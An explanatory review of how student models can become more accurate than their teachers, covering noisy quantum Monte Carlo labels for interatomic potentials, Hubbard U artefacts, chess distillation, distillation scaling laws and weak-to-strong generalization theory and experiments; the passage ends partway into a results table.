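An interatomic potential is a model that predicts the energy of a group of atoms, and the force on each one, from their positions. Researchers usually train such potentials on DFT calculations, but they can also use quantum Monte Carlo, which estimates the energy by sampling many random arrangements of the electrons. Quantum Monte Carlo generally has a smaller systematic error than DFT, but the sampling adds random error to every result, and halving that error takes four times as much computer time.

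Ceperley, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Training models using forces computed by stochastic electronic structure methods*, tested how much this noise harms a student. They used an existing formula for the forces between silicon atoms as the known truth and added artificial noise to its answers. They then trained a neural network on 660 to 4,620 arrangements of 64 atoms. The more arrangements they used, the more noise they added to each, to mimic spreading a fixed amount of computer time over more calculations. The table gives typical errors in the forces, in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström (meV/Å).

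| Training arrangements | Noise in the labels | Student's error | Student's error with noise-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 660 | 113 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| 1,540 | 173 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| 4,620 | 300 | 3.9 | 1.2 |

In the last row, the student's error is about 77 times smaller than the noise in its labels. The student also did better with many rough labels than with a few precise ones.

These results come from 100 new arrangements close to silicon's normal density, which were easy to predict. On 400 harder arrangements from the training set, the best student's error was 67 meV/Å, and noise-free labels reduced it only to 43 meV/Å. Energies improved less than forces. With noise of 60 meV in the energy labels, the student's energy error was 33 meV, and the smaller training sets gave erratic energies even without noise. One reason is that each arrangement supplies a single energy but 192 force components,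 three for each atom.

Ceperley and colleagues explain the averaging with a simpler example, in which they fitted a curve with five adjustable parameters to 50 points. The noise in the points had a standard deviation of 1, while the typical error of the curve was about 0.33. Its squared error was therefore about a tenth of the noise variance, as expected with ten points per parameter. For fits of this kind, the error due to noise depends only on the total computer time, not on how many calculations share it. Dividing the same time among more calculations therefore does not increase this error, and it covers more arrangements of the atoms.

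*Nuclear gradients from auxiliary-field quantum Monte Carlo* (2026) similarly reports that models trained on energies and forces from actual quantum Monte Carlo calculations were reliable despite the noise, provided there was enough data.

Quantum Monte Carlo also has systematic errors, which more sampling does not remove. Many versions have to assume where the electrons' wavefunction changes sign, and a wrong assumption shifts the answer the same way in every run. Ceperley and colleagues count this fixed-node error separately from the noise and judge it to be very small in hydrogen at high pressure. They had calculated forces for more than 16,000 arrangements of hydrogen, with noise of about 77 meV/Å. Nobody knows the true forces in this material, so they could not measure the student's error directly the way they had for silicon.

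*Self-consistency error correction for accurate machine learning potentials from variational Monte Carlo* (2025), by other researchers, reports a larger systematic error in the same material. They saved computer time by optimising only part of the wavefunction, but this biased the forces, and potentials trained on them were much less accurate. Potentials trained on the corrected data agreed, within statistical uncertainty, with one trained on fully optimised calculations.

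*Learning Density Functionals from Noisy Quantum Data* (2024) compares both kinds of error in neural networks trained to predict energies from the kind of data quantum computers produce. Some labels contained random error because they came from a limited number of measurements. When this noise was high, the network's mean squared error was less than a tenth of the labels'. Other labels came from an algorithm that searches for the lowest-energy state but may stop short of it. The network's errors on these followed the same pattern as the errors in its training data, so it had learned the bias.

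### Repulsion learned from inconsistent corrections

A DFT calculation has almost no random error for a student to remove. *Upscaling DFT-trained machine-learning interatomic potential toward Quantum Monte Carlo accuracy* (2026) states that "DFT-trained potentials reproduce DFT".

*Better without U* (Warford, Thiemann and Csányi, 2026) traces a serious fault in several widely used potentials to their training labels. The labels follow the settings of the Materials Project, a public database of DFT calculations. Its standard functional, PBE, makes large errors for the oxides and fluorides of some metals because it spreads certain electrons too widely. A correction called Hubbard U reduces these errors by adding energy wherever an orbital is only partly filled. But it works poorly for pure metals, so the Materials Project applies it only when the simulated material contains oxygen or fluorine,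 and only to eight metals, including iron, nickel and chromium.

This rule was meant to predict which compounds are stable, and it does that well once a further adjustment brings the two sets of energies into line. Without the adjustment, the energies are not comparable, because the corrected energy is higher by an average of 0.46 electronvolts (eV) per atom for identical structures. For example, the separate PBE energies of a chromium slab and a distant oxygen molecule add up to about −683 eV, and PBE gives about the same total when both are in one simulation. But the database settings give a higher energy for the combined system, because the presence of oxygen triggers the correction for every chromium atom. In the training data, oxygen therefore seems to raise the metal's energy even from a distance.

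Most of these potentials calculate an atom's energy from its neighbours within about 6 ångströms. A potential trained on both sets of energies has to connect them, so its predicted energy rises as oxygen comes within range of the metal, which means the force is repulsive. One such potential, MACE-OMAT-0, predicts that oxygen does not bind to any of the eight metals and that a layer of iron drifts away from a layer of iron oxide. PBE predicts that both pairs bind, and real iron rusts because oxygen binds to it. For palladium and aluminium, which the Materials Project does not correct, the layers stayed together.

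The fault was worse in MACE-OMAT-0 than in an earlier potential, MACE-MP-0b3, even though MACE-OMAT-0 was trained on a dataset over 60 times larger. The two datasets used identical Hubbard U settings. The earlier potential made oxygen bind too weakly, while the newer one made it fly off. Warford and colleagues link the difference to how much oxygen the training structures contained. In structures with little oxygen, a metal atom's nearest oxygen is often at the edge of the metal atom's range, so the potential learns that the energy jumps as soon as any oxygen comes within range. Potentials with other architectures had the same fault.

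Changing the labels fixed most of the problem. Additional training on a dataset without the correction brought MACE-OMAT-0 close to PBE. For existing datasets, Warford and colleagues calculated a constant shift for each of the eight metals, using 25,094 structures that had energies both with and without the correction. The shift cut the average gap between the two energies from 0.46 to 0.014 eV per atom, and a potential trained on the shifted energies made much smaller errors. These comparisons are with PBE rather than experiment, so a repaired potential can still have all of PBE's errors.

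### A chess network and its teacher

Chess games have winners, so a student model can be tested without relying on its teacher's evaluations. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, searches through many continuations before it evaluates a move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues distilled Stockfish into neural networks that do not search. They took positions from 10 million online games and gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. The networks learned to predict these 15.3 billion estimates.

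The researchers then held a tournament and calculated Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, from the results. They also tested each player on 10,000 chess puzzles.

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Network with 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Network with 136 million parameters | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Network with 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
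| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move (the teacher) | 2711 | 99.8% |

Under the usual Elo formula, a gap of 412 points means the largest network would score about one point in every 12 games against its teacher. The network's rating of 2895 in online games against humans does not mean that it overtook Stockfish, because ratings from different pools of opponents are not comparable. Against other programs on the same site, the network was rated 2299 and Stockfish 2713.

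Most of the gap between the networks and Stockfish, their teacher, seems to come from imperfect copying. The larger networks played better, and the largest still made tactical mistakes that Stockfish's search would avoid. We therefore cannot tell from this result how many of Stockfish's own errors a closer copy would inherit. Ruoss and colleagues write that their method "is unlikely to significantly outperform the oracle" (the teacher).

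One weakness came directly from the labels. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score, and Ruoss and colleagues recorded all such cases as a 100% chance of winning. The labels therefore did not distinguish a mate in three moves from a mate in five. In overwhelmingly winning positions, the network sometimes switched between plans and failed to finish the game. More labels of the same kind would not have helped. They worked around the problem by using Stockfish to choose among the network's top moves in these positions.

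### Larger students and more data

A student larger than its teacher should have less trouble copying it. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, using language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Their students learned to match the probabilities that a teacher assigned to the next token (a word or part of a word). They measured each student's accuracy, rather than its fidelity to the teacher, by its loss on real text, which is lower when the student gives more probability to the token that actually comes next.

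They found that the results closely follow a formula with two parts:

student's loss = teacher's loss + imitation term

The imitation term shrinks towards zero as the student gets larger and trains on more text, so the student's loss approaches the teacher's. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. Beyond some point, a better teacher makes the student worse, because the student can no longer imitate it well and the imitation term grows faster than the teacher's loss falls.

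The imitation term is never negative, so under the formula a student's loss cannot be lower than its teacher's. In the experiments, some students larger than their teachers did achieve a lower loss, but only when training text was limited. As the researchers increased the amount, up to 512 billion tokens, the student's loss rose until it matched the teacher's. Busbridge and colleagues explain this rise by noting that a larger student can represent everything its teacher does, and with enough examples it will. They do not explain why the student's loss was lower with less text.

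Averaging is a plausible explanation. A language model assigns the same probabilities every time it reads the same text, so its errors are not random in the way quantum Monte Carlo noise is. But a student that has seen little text cannot distinguish many of the passages its teacher treats differently, so some of the teacher's errors may cancel across them. With more text, the student learns those distinctions and the errors along with them. The same teacher error can therefore behave as random for one student and as systematic for another with more data. This would also fit the results of Stanton and colleagues, where the accuracy of student image classifiers fell back towards the teacher's as the training set grew.

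Busbridge and colleagues also trained models without a teacher, directly on real text, which is the measured outcome for these language models. Distillation gave better results when the student's training data or computing power was modest and a teacher already existed. With enough of either, training on real text did at least as well as distillation from even the best-chosen teacher.

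## Errors the student cannot represent

A student larger than its teacher can learn to copy all of the teacher's errors, but a student limited to simpler patterns cannot fully reproduce the teacher's answers. If the truth is simple and the teacher's errors are complicated, most of what the student fails to reproduce is error.

Suppose the true values at three evenly spaced inputs are 10, 20 and 30, and the teacher predicts 12, 19 and 32. A straight-line student fitted to the teacher's predictions by least squares predicts 11, 21 and 31. The teacher's errors of 2, −1 and 2 are the sum of a constant error of 1 and a bend of 1, −2 and 1. A straight line can reproduce the constant error but not the bend, so the student's mean squared error is 1, compared with the teacher's 3.

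### Misfit and gain

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) uses the term "misfit" for the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels, which is |d|² in the error identity. In the example, the student's predictions differ from the teacher's labels by −1, 2 and −1, so the misfit is 2. The student's error is lower than the teacher's by exactly this amount.

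Charikar and colleagues prove that the gain is at least as large as the misfit whenever the student's class of functions is convex and contains the true function. A class is convex if every weighted average of two of its functions is also in the class. Straight lines form a convex class because a weighted average of two lines is a line. Training only a network's last linear layer, a common way to adapt a large model to a task, also gives a convex class.

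The proof treats functions as points and the mean squared difference between two functions as the squared distance between them. The student s is the point in its class closest to the teacher t, and the truth y is also in the class. Now move the student a small fraction λ of the way towards the truth. Convexity keeps it inside the class, so it cannot end up closer to the teacher than s was:

|s − t + λ(y − s)|² ≥ |s − t|²

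Expanding the left side, subtracting |s − t|² and dividing by λ gives

2⟨s − t, y − s⟩ + λ|y − s|² ≥ 0

This holds however small λ is, so ⟨s − t, y − s⟩ cannot be negative. Geometrically, the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth meet at a right angle or a wider one. The teacher's error is therefore

|y − t|² = |y − s|² + |s − t|² + 2⟨s − t, y − s⟩ ≥ |y − s|² + |s − t|²

The teacher's error is at least the student's error plus the misfit. For a linear class, such as all straight lines, the angle is exactly a right angle and the result is Pythagoras' theorem.

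The proof does not require the teacher's errors to be random. A student can avoid a systematic error that no amount of averaging would remove, provided no model in the student's class can represent that error. But a student that can reproduce the teacher perfectly has no misfit, so the theorem guarantees no gain.

The theorem also assumes unlimited labels. Charikar and colleagues extend it to finite data and to a true function that lies near the class but not in it, which adds error terms to the result. One of these terms shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so making it ten times smaller requires 10,000 times as many labels. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, the gain still matched the misfit closely. They also found that, with little data, a less expressive model learned a better representation of the inputs than a more expressive one and could improve on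 the more expressive model's labels.

Engineers can measure the misfit without true labels. But using it to forecast the gain assumes that the truth lies in the student's class, which unlabelled data cannot establish.

### When the truth lies outside the student's class

If the truth is a curve and the student can only draw straight lines, even perfect labels leave it with some error. Li and Cai call this the floor, A, and give an exact formula for a projection student, one that always finds the closest function in a linear class. Split the teacher's error into the part the class contains, Pe, and the rest, Qe. Then

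teacher's error = |Pe|² + |Qe|²

student's error = A + |Pe|²

The student inherits Pe, the part of the teacher's error it can represent, and filters out Qe, the part it cannot, but the floor A adds to its own error. Its gain is therefore |Qe|² − A, so it is less accurate than the teacher when |Qe|² is smaller than A. When A is 0, the gain equals the misfit, as in the straight-line example.

Li and Cai show how much the split between filtered and inherited error matters, using two situations in which the teacher's squared error is 5 and the floor is 2. In one, the student filters out 4 and inherits 1, so its error is 3. In the other, it filters out 1 and inherits 4, so its error is 6. Four cases are enough to reproduce these figures. Suppose the student cannot tell the cases apart, so it has to give them all the same answer, which under least squares is the average of its labels.

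| Case | Truth | Teacher 1 | Student 1 | Teacher 2 | Student 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 15 | 11 | 15 | 12 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| Mean squared error | | 5 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Trained on the truth, this student would answer 10 every time, with a mean squared error of 2. Both teachers are off by 3, 1, 1 and 3, so their accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer either. But Teacher 1 is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and its average error is only 1, while Teacher 2 is always too high, by 2 on average. The student can copy only the average error, which adds 1 to its mean squared error if it learns from Teacher 1 and 4 if it learns from Teacher 2.

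In neural networks, how much of the teacher's error the student inherits depends on the features each model uses, meaning the properties of the input it bases its answer on. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li et al., 2025) analyses the part of the teacher's error that comes from the chance make-up of its training data. A fine-tuned student inherits this error in the features it shares with the teacher and reduces it in the others. A student may therefore gain more when its features differ greatly from the teacher's.

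### Stronger regularisation

Training can also filter out errors that the student can represent, if the training rule discourages them. Ridge regression, a standard form of regularisation, adds a penalty on the squares of the model's weights, which pulls them towards zero. Suppose a true weight is 2 and the teacher's estimate of it has a random error with a standard deviation of 2, so its mean squared error is 4. If the penalty makes the student learn half the teacher's weight, the student's estimate is too low by 1 on average, and its random error has a standard deviation of 1. Its mean squared error is 1² + 1² = 2.

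The teacher made this error when it learned from its own limited data, and it repeats the same error in every label, so more labels would not average it out. Shrinking the weight reduces it.

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student can gain in this way when the teacher's own penalty was too weak. A penalty that matches the structure of the true function can also help. If that function does not depend on some input, a heavy penalty on the input's weight removes the teacher's error there without adding new error. When the teacher's penalty already suits the true function, extra shrinkage does harm, as does the learning rule in Li and Cai's earlier example, which halves even perfect labels.

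### Too few labels to copy the teacher

In these examples the student has something the teacher lacks, either a more suitable class of functions or a better penalty. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows that the student can outperform the teacher without either advantage. The teacher and student are linear models with the same inputs, and both train to convergence with no penalty. The student has fewer labels than weights, so many sets of weights fit its labels perfectly, and training leads to the set with the smallest sum of squares.

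A model with two weights shows how this can help. Suppose the first input is always 3, the second is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the truth equals the first input, so the true weights are 1 and 0. The teacher has learned the weights 1 and 2, so it answers 5 or 1 when the truth is 3, for a mean squared error of 4. A student trained on one of the teacher's labels learns the smallest weights that fit it. If the second input was 1, the label is 5 and the student learns the weights 1.5 and 0.5, for a mean squared error of 2.5. If the second input was −1, the label is 1 and the student learns the weights 0.3 and −0.1, for an error of 4.42. The student's error averages 3.46, which is lower than the teacher's, though the student does worse than the teacher in the second case. Once the student has seen both kinds of input, only the teacher's weights fit, and the student's error is also 4.

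With many weights, the student can become more accurate than the teacher only if the number of labels falls in a certain range. With too few labels, the student misses much of the true pattern, and with too many, it learns the teacher's errors. Zeinalpour and Najafi calculate this range from the amount of noise in the teacher's training data and from how unevenly the inputs vary. In some settings the range includes every number of labels below the number of weights, and in others there are two separate ranges.

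Zeinalpour and Najafi also analyse a student with more features than its teacher. In that case, how much of the teacher's error reaches the student depends on whichever is scarcer, the labels or the student's features. Adding more of the other only makes the student's estimates less noisy. They see the same pattern in Busbridge and colleagues' language models, and their theory offers a possible mechanism for it, though it covers only linear models.

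### Correction by neighbouring examples

The results so far concern numerical predictions. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies classification with teachers that always give the same answer to the same input and may give no answer to some inputs. Its example is a rule that labels a text positive if it contains the word "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise leaves it unlabelled.

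A student that only weighs individual words can reproduce this rule exactly by giving weight to only those two words. It then repeats all of the rule's mistakes and can only guess about the unlabelled texts. Lang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model that represents texts with similar meanings by similar numbers. This student was more accurate than the rule on the texts the rule had labelled, and it did reasonably well on the rest.

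Suppose a review calls a film "an incredible waste of time" and the rule labels it positive. Its four nearest neighbours mean much the same but contain "horrible", so the rule labels them negative. If the student has to treat all five alike, it fits the rule's labels best by calling them all negative, because that contradicts one label rather than four. Negative is also the correct label for all five.

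The proof requires expansion, meaning that any large group of wrongly labelled examples has many correctly labelled neighbours. It also requires that the student usually gives neighbours the same answer, and that fewer than half the labels in each class are wrong. Earlier proofs required the student to give nearly all neighbours the same answer, whereas Lang and colleagues require this only on average. They show how to check for expansion on a finite sample and found evidence of it in a limited set of experiments on real data. Expansion fails where a teacher gets a whole kind of question wrong, because the neighbours are then wrongly labelled too.

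*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that a similar correction can happen in a small image-recognition network. In its model, some images contain an easy clue, such as a dog's face, some contain a hard one, such as its tail, and some contain both. The teacher is a linear network that can use only the easy clue, so it is right half the time on images with only the hard clue. On images with both, the teacher usually gives the correct label by using the easy clue, and the student, a two-layer network, can learn from those labels what the hard clue means. The student can then classify images that the teacher could only guess at. This works only if images with both clues are common enough.

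How long the student trains also matters. With plenty of data, Oh and colleagues' student reached almost zero error on new images early in training, while its predictions still differed from many of the teacher's labels. When the researchers kept training it until it fitted every label, its error on new images rose almost to the teacher's.

### Early stopping and the quadratic limit

Burns and colleagues also saw students overfit weak labels when they fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family. Stopping training early can help because gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains neural networks, learns some patterns much faster than others. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) work out the consequences for two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer and a trained second layer. The teacher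 fits the truth as well as its limited number of neurons allows. The student has infinitely many neurons, starts from zero and learns from the teacher's answers.

After training for time t, the student has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ψt) of each pattern in the teacher's answers, where ψ is the speed at which it learns that pattern. Suppose the truth is a pattern with speed 1 and the teacher's errors are in patterns with speed 0.01. At t = 5, the student has learned 99% of the truth and 5% of the errors. With unlimited training, it learns both completely and has exactly the teacher's error.

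Perfect timing still leaves some error, because a teacher with too few neurons also understates the true pattern. Suppose the true pattern has an average square of 1 and the teacher has a mean squared error of L. If the teacher is a least-squares fit, its answers contain the true pattern at 1 − L of its full size, plus unrelated patterns with an average square of L(1 − L). The shortfall in the true pattern contributes L² to the error, so the teacher's total error is L² + L(1 − L) = L. A student cannot make up this shortfall, because training from zero never takes a pattern beyond its size in the labels. Even if the student filtered out all the unrelated patterns, its error would therefore be L².

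Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* that the student's error in random feature networks cannot fall below the order of the teacher's error squared. Ignoring constant factors, the limit is 0.01 for a teacher with an error of 0.1, 0.25 for an error of 0.5, and 0.81 for an error of 0.9, so an accurate student needs a fairly accurate teacher. Oliveira and Paquette show that stopping training at a suitable time reaches this limit, up to a constant factor, when the truth is a single pattern. Their formulas rest on an approximation but closely matched their simulations. If the truth combines several patterns, there may be no stopping time that suits them all, and the gain can be smaller.

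This limit applies to numerical predictions, where understating a pattern is an error, whereas a classifier only has to get the sign right. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) analyses a simplified classification problem in which a student can become almost perfect from labels that are close to random guesses. The student has an advantage, because its inputs show the relevant pattern more clearly than the teacher's do. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization is Nearly Inevitable (in Linear Models)* (Geng, Hansen and Li, 2026) also studies classifiers, and Zeinalpour and Najafi describe the student's gain there as another effect of stopping before convergence.

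### The Bayesian objection

If students become more accurate than their teachers by failing to fit the teachers' mistakes, a student powerful enough to fit those mistakes should not improve on its teacher. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument in Bayesian terms. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses and shifts probability towards those that best predict the data. A very strong student will have a hypothesis that describes the weak teacher, mistakes included. That hypothesis predicts the teacher's labels better than the truth does, so with enough labels the student should settle on it.

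The post's author partly answers this by arguing that a student can have every hypothesis the teacher has and still be unable to imitate it. For example, a teacher might be undecided between two hypotheses, that a coin always lands heads and that it always lands tails. If it labels each toss separately, the labels are a random mixture of heads and tails. A student with only the same two hypotheses cannot predict that mixture, because it would need a third hypothesis, that the coin is fair. The author compares this to video-game emulators, which need a much more powerful computer than the console they imitate. A commenter objected that this teacher would produce all heads or all tails, and the example does depend on labelling the tosses one at a time. Even if the example holds, it shows only that a student must be much stronger than the teacher to copy everything, and the author accepts that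 a large enough gap would end in imitation.

Oliveira and Paquette's student illustrates that limit. It is infinitely wide and can represent everything the teacher does, and with unlimited training it becomes an exact copy. But if training stops in time, the student is more accurate than its teacher. The objection is therefore right about unlimited training, but it does not rule out a gain from shorter training. That gain depends on the student learning the truth before it learns the teacher's errors, which a more powerful student may still do.

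Experiments with language models give the objection some support. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) trained models of several sizes on 50 billion tokens each, with teachers of different sizes. None of the smaller teachers made the largest student, with 8 billion parameters, better at predicting the kind of text it was trained on. But learning from smaller teachers still helped students predict other kinds of text and perform better on later tasks.

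The LessWrong author proposes limiting how far the teacher can change the student's beliefs. An ordinary Bayesian update treats each label as certain. A softer update might only double the odds that the label is right, from 2:1 to 4:1, which raises the probability from two thirds to four fifths. Soft updates alone would only slow the imitation, because enough of them add up to certainty. The author therefore also proposes capping the teacher's total influence. If each label counted for half as much as the one before, for example, infinitely many labels would count for no more than two full ones. The post leaves the details open, including how to choose the cap. Early stopping does something similar in practice, because it limits how much the student can learn from the labels, however many there are.

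When the teacher has limited influence, the result depends more on what the student already knew. In one model that Moniri and Hassani analyse, the student learns the easy features of a task from its teacher and relies on its own earlier, broader training for harder ones that the teacher cannot capture.

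## Labels that bring out what the student already knows

A pretrained student may need to learn very little from its labels. A language model that has read millions of film reviews has probably learned to tell praise from complaint, because this helps it predict the next word. The labels then only have to indicate that the task is to judge whether a review is positive, rather than its length or the kind of film it covers. AI researchers call this use of labels elicitation.

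Fairly inaccurate labels can be enough to bring out what a student already knows. Suppose a student can already tell with 95% accuracy whether a film review is positive, and can also tell whether the review is long and whether the film is a comedy. A teacher that makes random errors labels 100 reviews as positive or negative and gets 70 right. The student's own judgement will match about 68 of the labels. If length and genre are unrelated to the labels, each will match about 50, and rarely more than 60. The student's own judgement therefore fits the labels best of the three, and it is far more accurate than the teacher. This fails if the teacher's errors follow a pattern that the student can learn, because copying the teacher then fits the labels even better.

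### The weak-to-strong experiments

Burns and colleagues expected weak-to-strong generalization because they thought a weak model's labels could elicit what a strong model already knows. They had in mind a future in which people must train AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Nobody can reliably label a million lines of complicated code as safe or unsafe, but a model able to write that code may already represent whether it is safe. In their experiments, a small model stood in for the human and a large one for the more capable system.

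The researchers used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. For each task, they fine-tuned a small model on true labels, had it label a separate set of examples, and then fine-tuned a larger model on the examples it had labeled.

The models answered yes-or-no questions from 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and science. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was above 0.2 even with very weak teachers and often above 0.5 for the largest students.

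On chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move, PGR was close to 0 with the smallest teachers but could exceed 0.4 when the teacher was nearly as large as the student. All the models had seen chess games in pretraining. Training on labels from much weaker teachers made some students find the best move less often than they had before fine-tuning.

The third task was reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of two chatbot answers a person prefers, so that developers can use its scores to train the chatbot. Burns and colleagues used the company's data for ChatGPT. PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. They left open why the results differed from those on the language tasks.

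Other results support the idea that the students already had much of the knowledge. Five examples in a prompt can show a model which task to do but can hardly teach it the task. Yet on seven of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as they did after fine-tuning on true labels.

Burns and colleagues also froze a large model and trained only a linear classifier on its internal activations. With true labels, this classifier was right 72% of the time on average, compared with 82% for a fully fine-tuned model. When they first fine-tuned the model on the weak teacher's labels and then trained the classifier on true ones, its accuracy rose to 78%. Training on the teacher's flawed labels had made the true answers easier to read from the model's activations.

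For reward modelling, the student first learned to predict the text of the conversations, without any information about which answers people preferred. This raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by 0.1 to 0.2. Some of the answers came from people or stronger models, so the text may have helped the student indirectly.

### The confidence loss

When a student disagrees with its teacher, ordinary training pushes it towards the teacher's answer. Burns and colleagues changed the training target so that a student could keep its own answer:

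target = (1 − α) × teacher's probability of "yes" + α × student's own answer

The student's own answer counts as 1 if its probability of "yes" is above a cut-off and as 0 otherwise. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, so the student begins by learning from the teacher. For the largest students, α ends at 0.75.

Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Ordinary training pulls the student down towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student becomes slightly more confident. A student at 0.55 would have the same target if the cut-off were below 0.55. The method therefore also strengthens answers the student barely favours, including wrong ones. It can only help if the student's answers tend to be better than the teacher's.

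This confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the smallest teacher was paired with the largest student. It did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, and on some datasets it made little difference or made results worse. Burns and colleagues also set the cut-off so that half the answers in each batch counted as "yes", because they had balanced the datasets that way. Setting the cut-off this way is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers whose frequencies are roughly known.

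### How much the students copied

Suppose a teacher is right on 70 of 100 questions and its student agrees with it on 80. At most 70 of these agreements can be on correct answers, so the student must have copied at least 10 errors. Burns and colleagues found that with ordinary training, agreement was consistently high on all three kinds of task and, as in this example, often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy.

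In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. The student was learning the teacher's general pattern of mistakes rather than memorising individual labels, since it had not yet seen any of them twice. Stopping training when accuracy on true labels peaked would have raised PGR by about 0.05 in reward modelling and 0.15 on the language tasks. Someone without true labels can stop when the student best matches held-out weak labels, but on the language tasks this gained only about a third as much.

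Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models with little fine-tuning data. The confidence loss reduced copying further. In a few cases, the student agreed with the true labels more often than with the weak labels it had trained on.

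A student is also more likely to copy errors that are easy to predict. In one test on science questions, Burns and colleagues built teachers from a subset of the student's own features, so that the student could reproduce the teachers' labels exactly. The students improved little on these teachers. When the researchers instead flipped true labels at random to match the teachers' error rate, the students became much more accurate than their labels, as expected if random errors average out.

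They then made copying trivial by adding the teacher's verdict to every question, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct." Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss, although a few tasks kept a clear gain. The students presumably knew as much about the questions as before, but repeating the verdict was now the easiest way to fit the labels.

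The results of Burns and colleagues may not carry over to human supervisors. Pretraining text is full of human opinions and mistakes, so a future model will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. The models in the experiments had no comparable training in predicting what a smaller model would say. The researchers call this problem imitation saliency and say it may have inflated their results.

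Their other main caveat is pretraining leakage. The students' pretraining data included human answers to many questions like those in the tests, so they had already seen the level of performance the researchers wanted to elicit. A model could not have learned superhuman abilities from such examples, so those abilities may be harder to elicit.

Burns and colleagues tested this second concern with DINO image models, which are pretrained only on unlabelled pictures. The teacher was AlexNet, an older network that classified 56.6% of the test pictures correctly. They used AlexNet's labels to train a linear classifier on each DINO model's activations. One student reached 60.7% accuracy, with a ceiling of 63.7%, and a stronger one reached 64.2%, with a ceiling of 74.9%. The PGRs are 0.58 and 0.42, so elicitation can work without this kind of leakage, at least for recognising everyday objects.

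### Pretraining as a precondition

If weak labels bring out what a student learned in pretraining, the gain should be absent early in pretraining and appear later. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using 154 checkpoints, or saved copies, from the pretraining of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 from that of OLMo-7B. They trained each checkpoint to predict which of two chatbot answers is more helpful or less harmful, using labels from a model with about 1 billion parameters.

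The early checkpoints, including roughly the first 15 from Pythia, did not become more accurate than their teacher. Later ones did, and their accuracy rose with further pretraining before levelling off.

Yao and colleagues also found that students did better when a linear classifier could extract the correct answer from the pretrained model's activations. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, the classifier's accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy. This is less surprising given that the students were themselves linear layers on top of a frozen model. Training on weak labels cannot make such a layer extract an answer that no linear layer can extract.

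They explain the need for pretraining with a mathematical model in which the correct answer depends on a single direction in d-dimensional space. A student that starts in a random direction is almost perpendicular to the correct one. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√d, or 0.01 when d is 10,000. For the hard patterns they consider, the slope of the loss at that starting point is too small to distinguish from the random variation between examples. If the number of examples grows only in proportion to d, the student makes essentially no progress, even with true labels.

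In this model, pretraining finds the direction in which unlabelled data vary most. If that direction is close enough to the correct one, the student starts where the gradient is strong enough to guide training. Errors in the weak labels change the gradient, but if the change is small, training still moves the student closer to the correct direction until the effect of the errors cancels the rest of the gradient. The proof guarantees this only when the student starts within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the correct direction, depending on the pattern, but in simulations it worked from as far as 50 degrees. With much longer training, the simulated students drifted back towards the teacher's error.

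Students without pretraining can still outperform their teachers on easier problems, as the random feature networks in the previous section did. Yao and colleagues accept this and limit their claim to language models. Their experiments cover only judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, so they do not show when the gain would appear in mathematics or programming.

### Choosing which labels to trust

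Students copy predictable errors, so another approach is to remove those errors from the labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict whether each of the teacher's answers is right. Its input is the teacher's internal activation at the last token of the answer, which can contain evidence of a mistake even when the answer sounds confident. They train the network on questions with known answers, then use it to score the teacher's answers to a different set of questions without known answers. They train the student on the highest-scoring answers.

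The table shows some of their results as percentages of correct answers. The students in the last three columns trained on the same number of examples.

| Task and student | Teacher | Student before training | Weak labels, chosen at random or by difficulty | Weak labels, chosen by trust | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
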